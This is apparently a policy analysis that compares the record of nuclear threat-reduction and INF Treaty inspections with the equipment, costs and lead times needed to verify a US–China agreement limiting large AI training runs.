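In late 2014 Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The Defense Department's programme had already moved much of its work elsewhere. It helped destroy the most dangerous parts of Libya's and Syria's chemical arsenals and paid for equipment to detect smuggled weapons on Jordan's and Lebanon's borders with Syria. By December 2016 the programme was working in more than 40 countries, according to DTRA's *Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2016).

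For fiscal year 2016 Congress authorised $358.5 million for the programme, nearly 40 percent less than two years earlier. Almost 60 percent of the budget request was for reducing biological threats, mainly by making laboratories safer and helping countries detect disease outbreaks.

This work is harder to measure than the destruction of missiles. In 2012 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the department's attempts to measure it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Academy found that officials had trouble showing how training and better laboratories reduced threats to the United States, and advised them to set clear, measurable objectives before trying to judge success.

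## Do verification programmes stall in the same ways as dismantlement programmes?

The CTR programme's troubles might be a poor guide to verification. Most threat-reduction money paid for goods and work in the recipient state, which gained cranes, storage buildings or jobs. Verification gives other states information about whether the inspected state is complying with an agreement, and the inspected state gains little in return, except perhaps the right to make similar visits. Inspections must also continue for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas a dismantling project ends when the missiles are gone.

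Verification and dismantlement overlap, though. The Defense Department might have wasted less at Krasnoyarsk if it had been able to check Russia's fuel tanks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for designers of agreements on AI, reports that the United States put both activities in one agency in 1998, when it merged its treaty inspectors into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

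### Seven months to the first inspection

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, within three years. Each side could send inspectors to the other's missile bases, but neither had much practice at this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* records only five inspections in 1987 under an earlier European agreement on military exercises, one of them carried out by Americans.

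The Defense Department founded the On-Site Inspection Agency on 26 January 1988, and its first 40 or so staff arrived two weeks later. In mid-April, before the Senate had approved the INF Treaty, the agency began practice inspections at 31 American missile sites. The treaty took effect on 1 June, and the first American inspectors landed in Moscow on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing.

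Over the next 60 days, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams made 31, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. A chronology in the same history gives 133 American inspections, probably because it counts bases the Soviet Union had declared, rather than visits.

The table gives running totals at the end of each treaty year, from the chronology published by the Federation of American Scientists.

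| Date | American inspections | Soviet missiles destroyed | Soviet inspections | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | 244 | 945 | 96 | 324 |
| May 1990 | 346 | 1,646 | 142 | 495 |
| May 1991 | 421 | 1,846 | 207 | 846 |

Both countries destroyed their last missiles on time. The Defense Department was responsible for the American side of this work, so the normal pace of a large bureaucracy does not fully explain its slow start on CTR four years later.

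However, the comparison favours the inspectors because counting from the signature leaves out the negotiations. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years. For CTR, the count usually starts with an American law passed before negotiators had agreed anything with the recipient states. Other treaties did not necessarily start so quickly either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, but it did not take effect until 1994.

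### What made the speed possible

The treaty settled many details that CTR agreements left open. It listed the bases and the number of missiles at each. It limited most inspection teams to ten people and named the airports where they could arrive. The visiting country gave 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival but did not have to name the base until the team had arrived. The hosts then had nine hours to get the inspectors there.

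Even this text had gaps. Technical talks continued until May 1988, when the two foreign ministers settled the remaining problems. The two sides then exchanged corrected lists of their missiles. They also agreed to let a team from each country measure samples of the other's missiles and launchers, to give inspectors standard dimensions. They did not sign a full set of detailed procedures until December 1989, nearly 18 months after inspections began.

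The duties were also reciprocal. If Soviet officers had turned an American team away, they would have risked losing their own access to American bases. Under CTR, Russia could lose aid by refusing access, but it usually had no inspection rights of its own to lose. Reciprocity probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the good political relations at the time. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a linguist who took part in 34 inspections, was surprised at how far her Soviet hosts went to show that they were complying.

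The agency could staff its first inspection teams with existing government employees, so they did not have to wait for a company to win a contract. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, chose 20 team leaders himself. Most had at least 15 years' service, and he relied on their judgement because he had no time to write full guidance. By mid-March he had identified 200 people for the inspection, escort and monitoring teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. The Air Force flew them to the Soviet Union. Private contractors did some of the other work, including at the permanent post at Votkinsk.

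Because of the rush, the agency was short of support staff, and people commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded from this that an inspectorate needs trained inspectors and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect.

Finally, missiles are easy to count. Inspectors could identify most of them by measuring and weighing them, and because the treaty banned the whole class, they would not have to work out how many a country could keep after the deadline. The treaty avoided some harder problems by giving inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites they found suspicious and by letting each side remove the nuclear part of a warhead before destroying the missile.

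### Cheap visits and an expensive gate

American officials first expected the inspections to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that the INF Treaty would cost the United States $300 million to $520 million in one-time spending and $35 million to $75 million a year after that. These figures include the cost of destroying American missiles as well as the new agency's budget. GAO had difficulty identifying the true cost because agencies did not always record treaty spending separately.

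Short visits accounted for a small part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office put pay and travel for one short-notice inspection in the Soviet bloc at between $22,000 and $115,000. The treaty also let each country station up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's factories. The American team at Votkinsk, the town whose voters later rejected the rocket-motor plant, cost $10 million to $20 million a year.

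The United States spent roughly another $100 million on its own territory to stop Soviet inspectors living near a rocket-motor factory at Magna, Utah, from picking up unrelated communications. Protecting secrets from visitors was therefore one of the largest single costs of the treaty.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk factory had once assembled SS-20 missiles, which the treaty banned, but now assembled the SS-25, which was still legal. American officials worried that an SS-20 could leave the factory inside an SS-25 casing, so they developed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look inside. It cost about $40 million, including research. Soviet officials worried that the images would also reveal secrets about the SS-25.

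The American team arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988, but the machine did not enter use until March 1990. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that complex monitoring instruments had caused delays and that the United States had sometimes resorted to technological "overkill". The Soviet Union used no such machine at Magna.

When the Americans were finally ready to use CargoScan, Soviet officials objected to how it would store images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the safety rules. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through the machine. The two teams put the railcar in a building where the Americans could watch it. On 9 March the Soviet side removed the railcar, and two more missiles left the factory that day without being X-rayed.

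Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), his involvement showed that the administration feared critics would use the episode against the next arms treaties. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the machine's operation. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American inspectors were using it before the end of the month.

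Like many CTR disputes, this one began with American equipment at a sensitive Soviet site. It ended much sooner, partly because of the treaty. The treaty gave the Americans a right to scan the missiles, and a recent agreement set out procedures for the X-ray machine. They also had other ways to check, such as asking to look inside a missile canister, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet side opened one for them on 9 March. The delay to the X-rays therefore weakened the monitoring but did not stop it.

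### A method without an agreement

The INF inspectors counted missiles and never had to examine the plutonium in a warhead. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on that harder task in September 1996, when they began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for IAEA inspectors to check material the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. The IAEA's ordinary inspections were designed for civilian material, which inspectors can measure in detail. But the shape and composition of a weapon part are secret, and the inspectors would come from an international body whose members include many countries without nuclear weapons.

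The partners designed a device to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether there was enough of it. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, defines weapons-grade plutonium as at least 93 percent plutonium-239.

The device measured gamma rays and neutrons. Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a gamma-ray detector can identify plutonium and estimate the proportions of its isotopes. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once. A second detector can estimate the amount of plutonium-240 by counting how often neutrons arrive together. Combining that amount with the isotope proportions gives the total mass of plutonium.

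The raw readings could reveal design secrets, so the device kept them behind an "information barrier". Shielded electronics compared the readings with agreed limits and showed the inspector only whether the object had passed each test.

This protected the owner's secrets, but both sides then had to trust the device. Inspectors, who could not see the readings, had to be sure that it was not rigged to pass everything, and the owner had to be sure that it was not recording or leaking anything. Both had to test it with unclassified samples that might differ greatly from the stored objects. Even a working device could not prove that plutonium had come from a warhead, the issue that divided the two governments at Mayak.

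Technical experts provisionally agreed on the device's requirements. Between 1999 and 2001, negotiators also produced a model agreement for the inspections, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference paper on the legal framework. In 2000, an international conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called on governments to "complete and implement" the Initiative (Shea, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, 2001). The American and Russian ministers met the head of the IAEA in September 2001 to review progress. The Initiative ended in 2002, and neither country signed an agreement based on the model.

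The Initiative appears to have ended mainly for political reasons. Priorities had changed in Washington and Moscow, and neither government had much to lose by stopping. The Initiative grew out of separate statements by the American and Russian presidents, and each country would decide which of its material to release for inspection. The INF Treaty, by contrast, had required both countries to make fixed cuts by a fixed date and to accept inspections.

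The technology may have been an obstacle as well as the politics. Scientists did not demonstrate a prototype of the device until 2009, so in 2002 the partners had a design and a draft agreement but no proven machine. Trying to install the device might also have led to another dispute like the one over CargoScan.

As with the fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk, the Initiative's sponsors did much of the work and never used the result. The loss was smaller because an unused method, unlike an unused plant, doesn't need guards and heating. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, describe the model agreement as still a possible basis for future inspections.

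### Paying before the treaty and after it

Even the INF inspectors had one of CTR's early funding problems. An inspectorate has to hire people and build lodgings before a treaty takes effect, but Congress may not want to pay for a treaty that the Senate has not approved. The Congressional Budget Office warned in 1990 that the armed services might have to cover these costs at first with money meant for other purposes. CTR depended on a similar arrangement in its first two years. After the INF Treaty, GAO advised providing enough money for start-up before ratification.

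The Congressional Budget Office estimated that verifying and complying with five more agreements, including START I, would cost up to $3 billion at first and no more than about $0.7 billion a year afterwards. It expected smaller forces to eventually save at least $9 billion a year. The timing was a problem because the largest verification costs would come in the first two or three years, before most of the savings.

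The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) get most of their regular income from member governments, so their inspectors can run short of money if a large contributor pays late, even when no government objects to their work. The On-Site Inspection Agency, by contrast, depended on a single government, which wanted the inspections for its own security. An international body has more potential payers, but each has a reason to hope that others will cover a shortfall. This problem is closer to the one at Mayak, where Russia failed to pay its half and the United States paid more.

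A wider treaty can also cost more without saving more. The Congressional Budget Office expected this if a ban on chemical weapons were global rather than limited to the two superpowers, because inspectors would have to visit many more countries.

Governments sometimes pay for verification even without a treaty in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, yet it has an international network of about 300 stations to detect nuclear explosions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts this network among the strongest verification systems and finds no known major failure. The stations are useful once they start working, unlike a half-built disposal plant. However, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

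### Losing access, and looking in the wrong place

Inspections can stop even when both sides have the right to inspect. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each country to inspect the other's forces. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

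A political break does more damage to verification than to finished dismantling work, because the destroyed missiles are already gone, while an inspection from 2019 provides little evidence of what a country has now.

Verification can also fail when inspectors have all the access they asked for. The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and Baker found that it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Inspectors who find a violation may also have no power to end it. The Congressional Budget Office noted that in the 1970s and early 1980s the United States detected most of the Soviet activities it complained about but could not get Moscow to change its behaviour.

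These failures have no close equivalent in dismantlement, where donors normally know which missiles they are paying to destroy. They are a reason not to treat the INF Treaty's record as typical, since its inspectors mainly checked declared sites during a period of unusual cooperation.

### Which problems carry over

Three of CTR's problems clearly affect verification as well. Both kinds of programme need money before they can show results, depend on a government continuing to open its sites, and can stall over equipment that one side needs for evidence and the other sees as a threat to its secrets. Equipment may be a greater problem for verification, because workers can still cut up a missile with equipment from a supplier they distrust, while a measuring device is of little use unless both sides accept its readings.

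CTR's commercial failures mostly do not carry over to verification programmes. Inspectors don't need to find a business partner for a missile factory or a buyer for hearing aids. An inspected state also has no reason to ask another government to pay for a larger building or a car wash, unless the agreement also promises aid. But governments can still resist inspection for commercial reasons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about companies' confidential information.

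Construction problems affect some verification programmes much more than others. The INF inspectors began work with simple tools and people the government already employed, whereas the permanent post at Votkinsk needed housing, a specially equipped building and an X-ray machine. The housing was ready nine months after the team arrived, and the machine took almost another year. A verification programme can therefore avoid much of CTR's construction trouble if it can start with visits and simple measurements, but it is much more exposed if it has to build and test new equipment before it can check anything.

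## What would have to be built and paid for to verify an agreement on advanced AI?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may start a training run above a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), without notifying the other government. In a training run, AI chips process large amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers, called weights, that make up an AI model. To check compliance, each government would need to know where the other's data centres are, how many AI chips they hold and what those chips have computed. It would also need some confidence that the other had no secret data centres.

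Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. The table lists the work involved.

| Step | Available in 2026 | Still research | Who would supply it | Who would have to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Company records, permits, satellite images | Very little | Owners and their governments | The other government |
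| Count chips | Sales records, spot checks | Reliable tests for tampering | Chip makers and factories | Both governments |
| Inspect sites | Visits, cameras, switching chips off | Inspecting chips without exposing secrets | An inspectorate | AI companies and both governments |
| Check computations | Security features on some chips | Network devices, exact reruns, a neutral data centre | Chip makers, engineers, both governments | AI companies and both governments |
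| Find undeclared sites | Satellites and spies, for large sites | Finding small or hidden sites | Intelligence agencies | Whoever must act on the evidence |

### Where to set the threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this agreement with seven other proposals, two of which would start licensing at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times the agreement's lower threshold.

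The threshold determines how small a secret project inspectors must be able to find. The table shows roughly how long different numbers of chips would take to reach it. It assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Threshold | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
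| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 9 months | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit suits the higher of their two compute thresholds, 10^24 FLOP, because 16 chips would need years to reach it. But a small group of unmonitored chips could pass the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in less than three weeks, so enforcing that threshold would depend partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

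The compute threshold would probably have to fall over time, because as developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to train an equally capable model.

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

The declarations need little new technology. Each government would require owners to report their data centres and chips and would pass the lists to the other side, much as the INF Treaty's parties exchanged lists of missiles.

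Public data already provide a partial check on who owns advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

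Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and its catalogue covers facilities with just 15 percent of the chips. Governments could require much more information than researchers can find in permits and company documents.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all advanced processors, and three companies supply the special memory they need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

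Baker describes how inspectors could check a factory's reported output by fitting instruments to the machines to count chips, looking for unexplained purchases of materials, and monitoring the gates for undeclared shipments. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would report each move. Cameras could watch chips in transit. When owners scrapped chips, inspectors could watch the destruction, or the agreement could require a storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete.

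Baker adapted most of these methods from nuclear inspections, so the obstacle is more likely to be getting permission to inspect than inventing new methods. Sending Chinese inspectors to a TSMC factory in Taiwan would raise a political problem that better instruments could not solve, and China would have to admit foreigners to its own chip factories.

The governments would also have to decide which chips the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Leaving these processors out would make inspections much easier but would create a loophole.

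### Inspecting the sites

In Baker's scheme, inspectors arrive at short notice with a random selection of identifiers from the declared list. The operator shows them the corresponding chips, and they check that each one is there and that nobody has tampered with it. They also count the chips in the server rooms, search areas that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its declared plans. Some inspectors watch the exits so that staff can't move undeclared chips between rooms.

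Baker suggests that data centres hold every chip for a minimum period before moving it, so that an operator cannot explain a missing chip by claiming to have just shipped it elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues think governments could set up inspections by people fairly quickly, but that these would be too unreliable and too much of a security risk to support an agreement on their own. A company might reasonably worry, for example, about letting a rival government's staff near its model weights. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that future inspectors see fewer secrets.

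Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. But inspectors who find a chip intact and in the right place still learn little about what it computed last month. If they can't find out, Koopmanschap and Barten would fall back on switching the chips off and would keep checking that they stay off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a notification rule, which allows most computing to continue.

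### Checking what the chips have computed

This is the hardest technical step, because an AI company wants to keep its code, data and weights secret, while the other government wants proof that the company has not hidden a large training run. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to satisfy both sides, which share the same basic procedure.

Hardware in the data centre calculates a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters derived from the data the chips are using. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the company later changed the data. The inspecting government receives only these strings.

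It can later choose some of them and ask to have the underlying data checked. The company sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings, then test whether the work complied with the agreement. They could rerun a job to see whether chips that were supposedly answering customers' questions had been training a model. Only the result of the test leaves the building. The data centre would do much the same job as the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier, but for a far more complicated measurement.

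The first approach uses confidential computing, a set of security features on some of the latest AI chips. These features let an outsider confirm what code a chip is running without seeing the data. Since the features already exist, governments might be able to introduce this approach quickly for part of the world's compute.

However, both governments would have to trust the chip itself. Its maker, such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China, could have hidden something in the design. No known method can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. It is also unclear how well confidential computing would resist a determined government, and Harack and colleagues call for more research on this. Designing better features into new chips, and waiting for those chips to become a meaningful share of the total, would take several years.

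The second approach puts separate devices on the network cables. They don't need the most advanced chips, so the two governments could make them together in older factories that both can monitor. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such equipment in as little as several months. But they also say many questions remain about how difficult and costly their network scheme would be to use on a large scale, and how long that would take, so the estimate of several months is best read as an optimistic minimum.

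Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have since produced a more detailed design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device would sit between a data centre and the outside world and calculate commitments for all traffic in both directions. Optical splitters would copy the light signals so that each side could check the device's work with its own equipment, without having to trust the other's processors. The company could also confirm that the inspectors received only the commitments.

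Inspectors could check a random sample of the traffic. If a company had falsified a fraction *f* of its records, the chance of catching at least one false record in *k* random checks would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was. The company would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required.

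The design would not directly detect an undeclared training run inside the data centre, which is an important limitation for the sample rule, though it would make the finished model harder to get out. To detect the run itself, inspectors would probably need similar devices on the cables between the chips. A company might also hide information in ordinary-looking output, and preventing this depends on being able to rerun AI calculations exactly. Developers have recently made progress on this but have not fully solved it.

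No one has built the device either. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Engineers have built equipment that does some of the device's tasks at full speed, so the gap may be easier to close than it looks. Experts would still need to test a working demonstration by trying to defeat it.

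*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, finds that several tools on which international proposals depend "do not yet exist at governance grade". These include meters that record how much computation a chip performs, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to check compliance without exposing private data.

### Looking for undeclared sites

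Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would miss a training run at an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment. The chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers.

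A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was one small public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could help verify an agreement if power companies shared them. AI chips use power steadily day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 megawatts.

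Active concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. By the estimates above, 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, and 1,000 could do so in a month. Several smaller sites might also share a training run. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency.

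Inspectors would probably depend on national intelligence agencies for leads, as nuclear inspectors have. Baker found four countries where the IAEA had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation started mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. Such tips create a problem of trust, because an agency may not want to reveal how it obtained the evidence, and the accused government can call it invented.

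### Would inspections cost more than nuclear safeguards?

In 2023 Baker estimated that the direct burden of inspecting AI chips would be lower than, or roughly similar to, what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, with "roughly similar" meaning less than ten times higher. Baker compared the number of inspections, the number of items to examine and the disruption to business, but did not estimate a dollar budget.

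The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Baker used estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and assumed that many fewer had advanced AI chips. Another 2023 study, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres were above 10 megawatts, which its authors thought was probably too low. Visiting 1,325 sites twice a year would take 2,650 inspections, fewer than the IAEA carried out in either year.

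Counting smaller sites, the same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Visiting each one once a year would take three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out. Many have no AI chips, but inspectors might have to visit to confirm that. Companies have built more data centres since 2023.

Baker calculated the number of chips to examine each year as ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*), where *N* is the total number of chips, *M* is the number used to break the rule, and *p* is the desired chance of catching at least one of them. Baker assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips, a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90 percent chance of detection. Inspectors would then have to examine from 58,000 chips a year for the largest violation to 580,000 for the smallest. Baker estimated that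 the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items.

The growth in chips since 2023 does not overturn this estimate, because Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million is still less than 1 percent of the total that Baker assumed. The size of the violation matters more. Ten thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A developer could reach that limit of 10^24 FLOP by running about 80 chips for a year.

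With 80 chips in the formula and a total of 20.2 million, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year. This happens to match the top of Baker's range, because the stricter rule cancels out the smaller total. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reduce the number to about 58,000. At 10^22 FLOP, a single chip could break the rule in less than a year, so random checks would save no work and inspectors would have to monitor practically every chip.

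Disruption would also be greater under a strict rule. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, so at 580,000 examinations a year, the world's AI chips would lose about 0.8 percent of their working time. By comparison, Baker assumed that nuclear plants lose about 0.5 percent, or two days a year, to inspections.

These calculations support Baker's view that routine inspections would be affordable, unless the threshold is very low. But they depend on each chip keeping a reliable record of its work, or on inspectors having an equally good way to reconstruct that work, and nobody has yet developed such a method for this purpose. The estimate also covers only direct inspection costs, not the research, the neutral data centre, any changes to the chips or the search for hidden sites.

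### Published costs and lead times

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), a set of proposals for the American government, says that no AI verification technology is mature and that, even by some optimistic measures, "barely 50 people" in the world are working on it. An AI inspectorate would therefore find it harder than the On-Site Inspection Agency did to recruit its experts from the existing government workforce.

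The most specific published figures are for early development.

| Work or equipment | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a network device | A small team for a few months, plus cheaper parts | Cankaya and colleagues |
| One modern AI server for testing | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Fist and colleagues |
| One full rack of AI equipment | More than $3 million | Fist and colleagues |
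| An ideal group of test machines | Possibly tens of millions of dollars | Fist and colleagues |
| Devices separate from the AI chips | Possibly several months | Harack and colleagues |
| New security features on chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

A prototype would therefore be cheap by the standards of the AI industry, but the cost of a complete system is much less certain. Harack and colleagues' summary gives no price for the neutral data centre. Scher and colleagues' outline of an agreement to be introduced in stages gives the price of 16 chips but not of an inspectorate. Cankaya and colleagues think their device could serve data centres with more than 100,000 chips using equipment already on sale, but they do not say what a full installation would cost.

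### Who is paying

Fist and colleagues want the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium with industry. It would lend test equipment to researchers, award prizes and coordinate building a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the computing. In one competition, teams would run real AI jobs under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The competition should test the equipment better than a demonstration in which everyone wants it to work.

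Fist and colleagues suggest funding the prizes with charitable donations and the consortium with a mixture of public, private and charitable money. They also recommend that two American research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, start verification programmes. They set no total budget or completion date for the verification work. They say that no organisation is currently responsible for making sure the technology is ready when governments need it.

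There is no clear public evidence that any government has funded joint verification work with another. Small or classified projects may exist, but a secret American project would not achieve the main purpose of joint work, which is to let Chinese engineers examine the equipment before their government has to rely on it.

### The political position in autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, they asked the American government to support international work on technical and policy ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories said the world did not yet have the tools that would make a slowdown possible.

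In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These arrangements could give evaluators useful experience of working around company secrets, but they do not give the United States and China a way to check each other's companies.

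On 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel needs no inspectors or new chips, so the two governments could start using it long before they could verify a limit on training.

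## Would AI verification meet the same failures?

The talks and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification mechanisms (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No AI inspectorate exists, so any forecast of how such promises would fare has to draw on the record of other fields.

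Writers on AI agreements mostly draw on arms control treaties and the IAEA, and no published study appears to apply the CTR record to AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) comes close, because it examines what happens when one country helps a rival make a dangerous technology safer. It describes how American officials did not want to give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. The comparison of causes below therefore appears to be new, and its ratings are judgements that nobody else has tested.

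### How far the two cases differ

Russia was short of money in 1992, and the United States paid for work on Russian weapons that it feared. China, the other leading AI power, can pay its own share of the cost of verification. That would remove the arguments over foreign aid, but it would also leave the United States with less funding to withhold as leverage.

Chips are the nearest thing to aid that Washington could offer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has raised the possibility of letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them. But Harack and colleagues note that agreements to share chips work only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Each sale would also give inspectors more chips to track.

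Under AI verification, both sides would have duties, which was rarely the case under CTR. A government that closed its data centres to inspectors would lose the ability to inspect the other side's. That loss would matter less the more the government could already learn from spies and public records.

Private companies own most AI assets. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments develop and guard closely, with AI, where private industry has a much stronger role. AI companies could pay for verification equipment, which a bankrupt missile factory could not. They can also lobby against verification, and they have secrets to keep from each other as well as from foreign governments.

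Finally, AI verification would require little dismantling. A rule that developers must report large training runs leaves the chips in place and lets most work continue. CTR lost $195 million on two disposal plants, one of which had no land and the other nothing to process. AI verification needs no disposal plants. The main facility it would need is the neutral data centre for checking companies' records.

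CTR differs from AI verification in so many ways that its overall failure rate is a poor guide to how often AI verification would fail. Its individual causes of failure are more useful, because some depend on conditions that AI verification shares. The table rates each risk for AI verification relative to the same risk under CTR.

| Cause of failure | Condition that produced it under CTR | Does it hold for AI? | Risk |
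|---|---|---|---|
| Money from unwilling budgets | Congress gave permission to move money, but no new money | Partly, since companies could pay for much of the equipment | Lower |
| Slow choice of suppliers | Unfinished designs and few firms acceptable to both sides | Yes, and nobody sells the equipment yet | Higher |
| No duty to deliver | Agreements offered help and asked for little | Not if the text names the duties | Lower |
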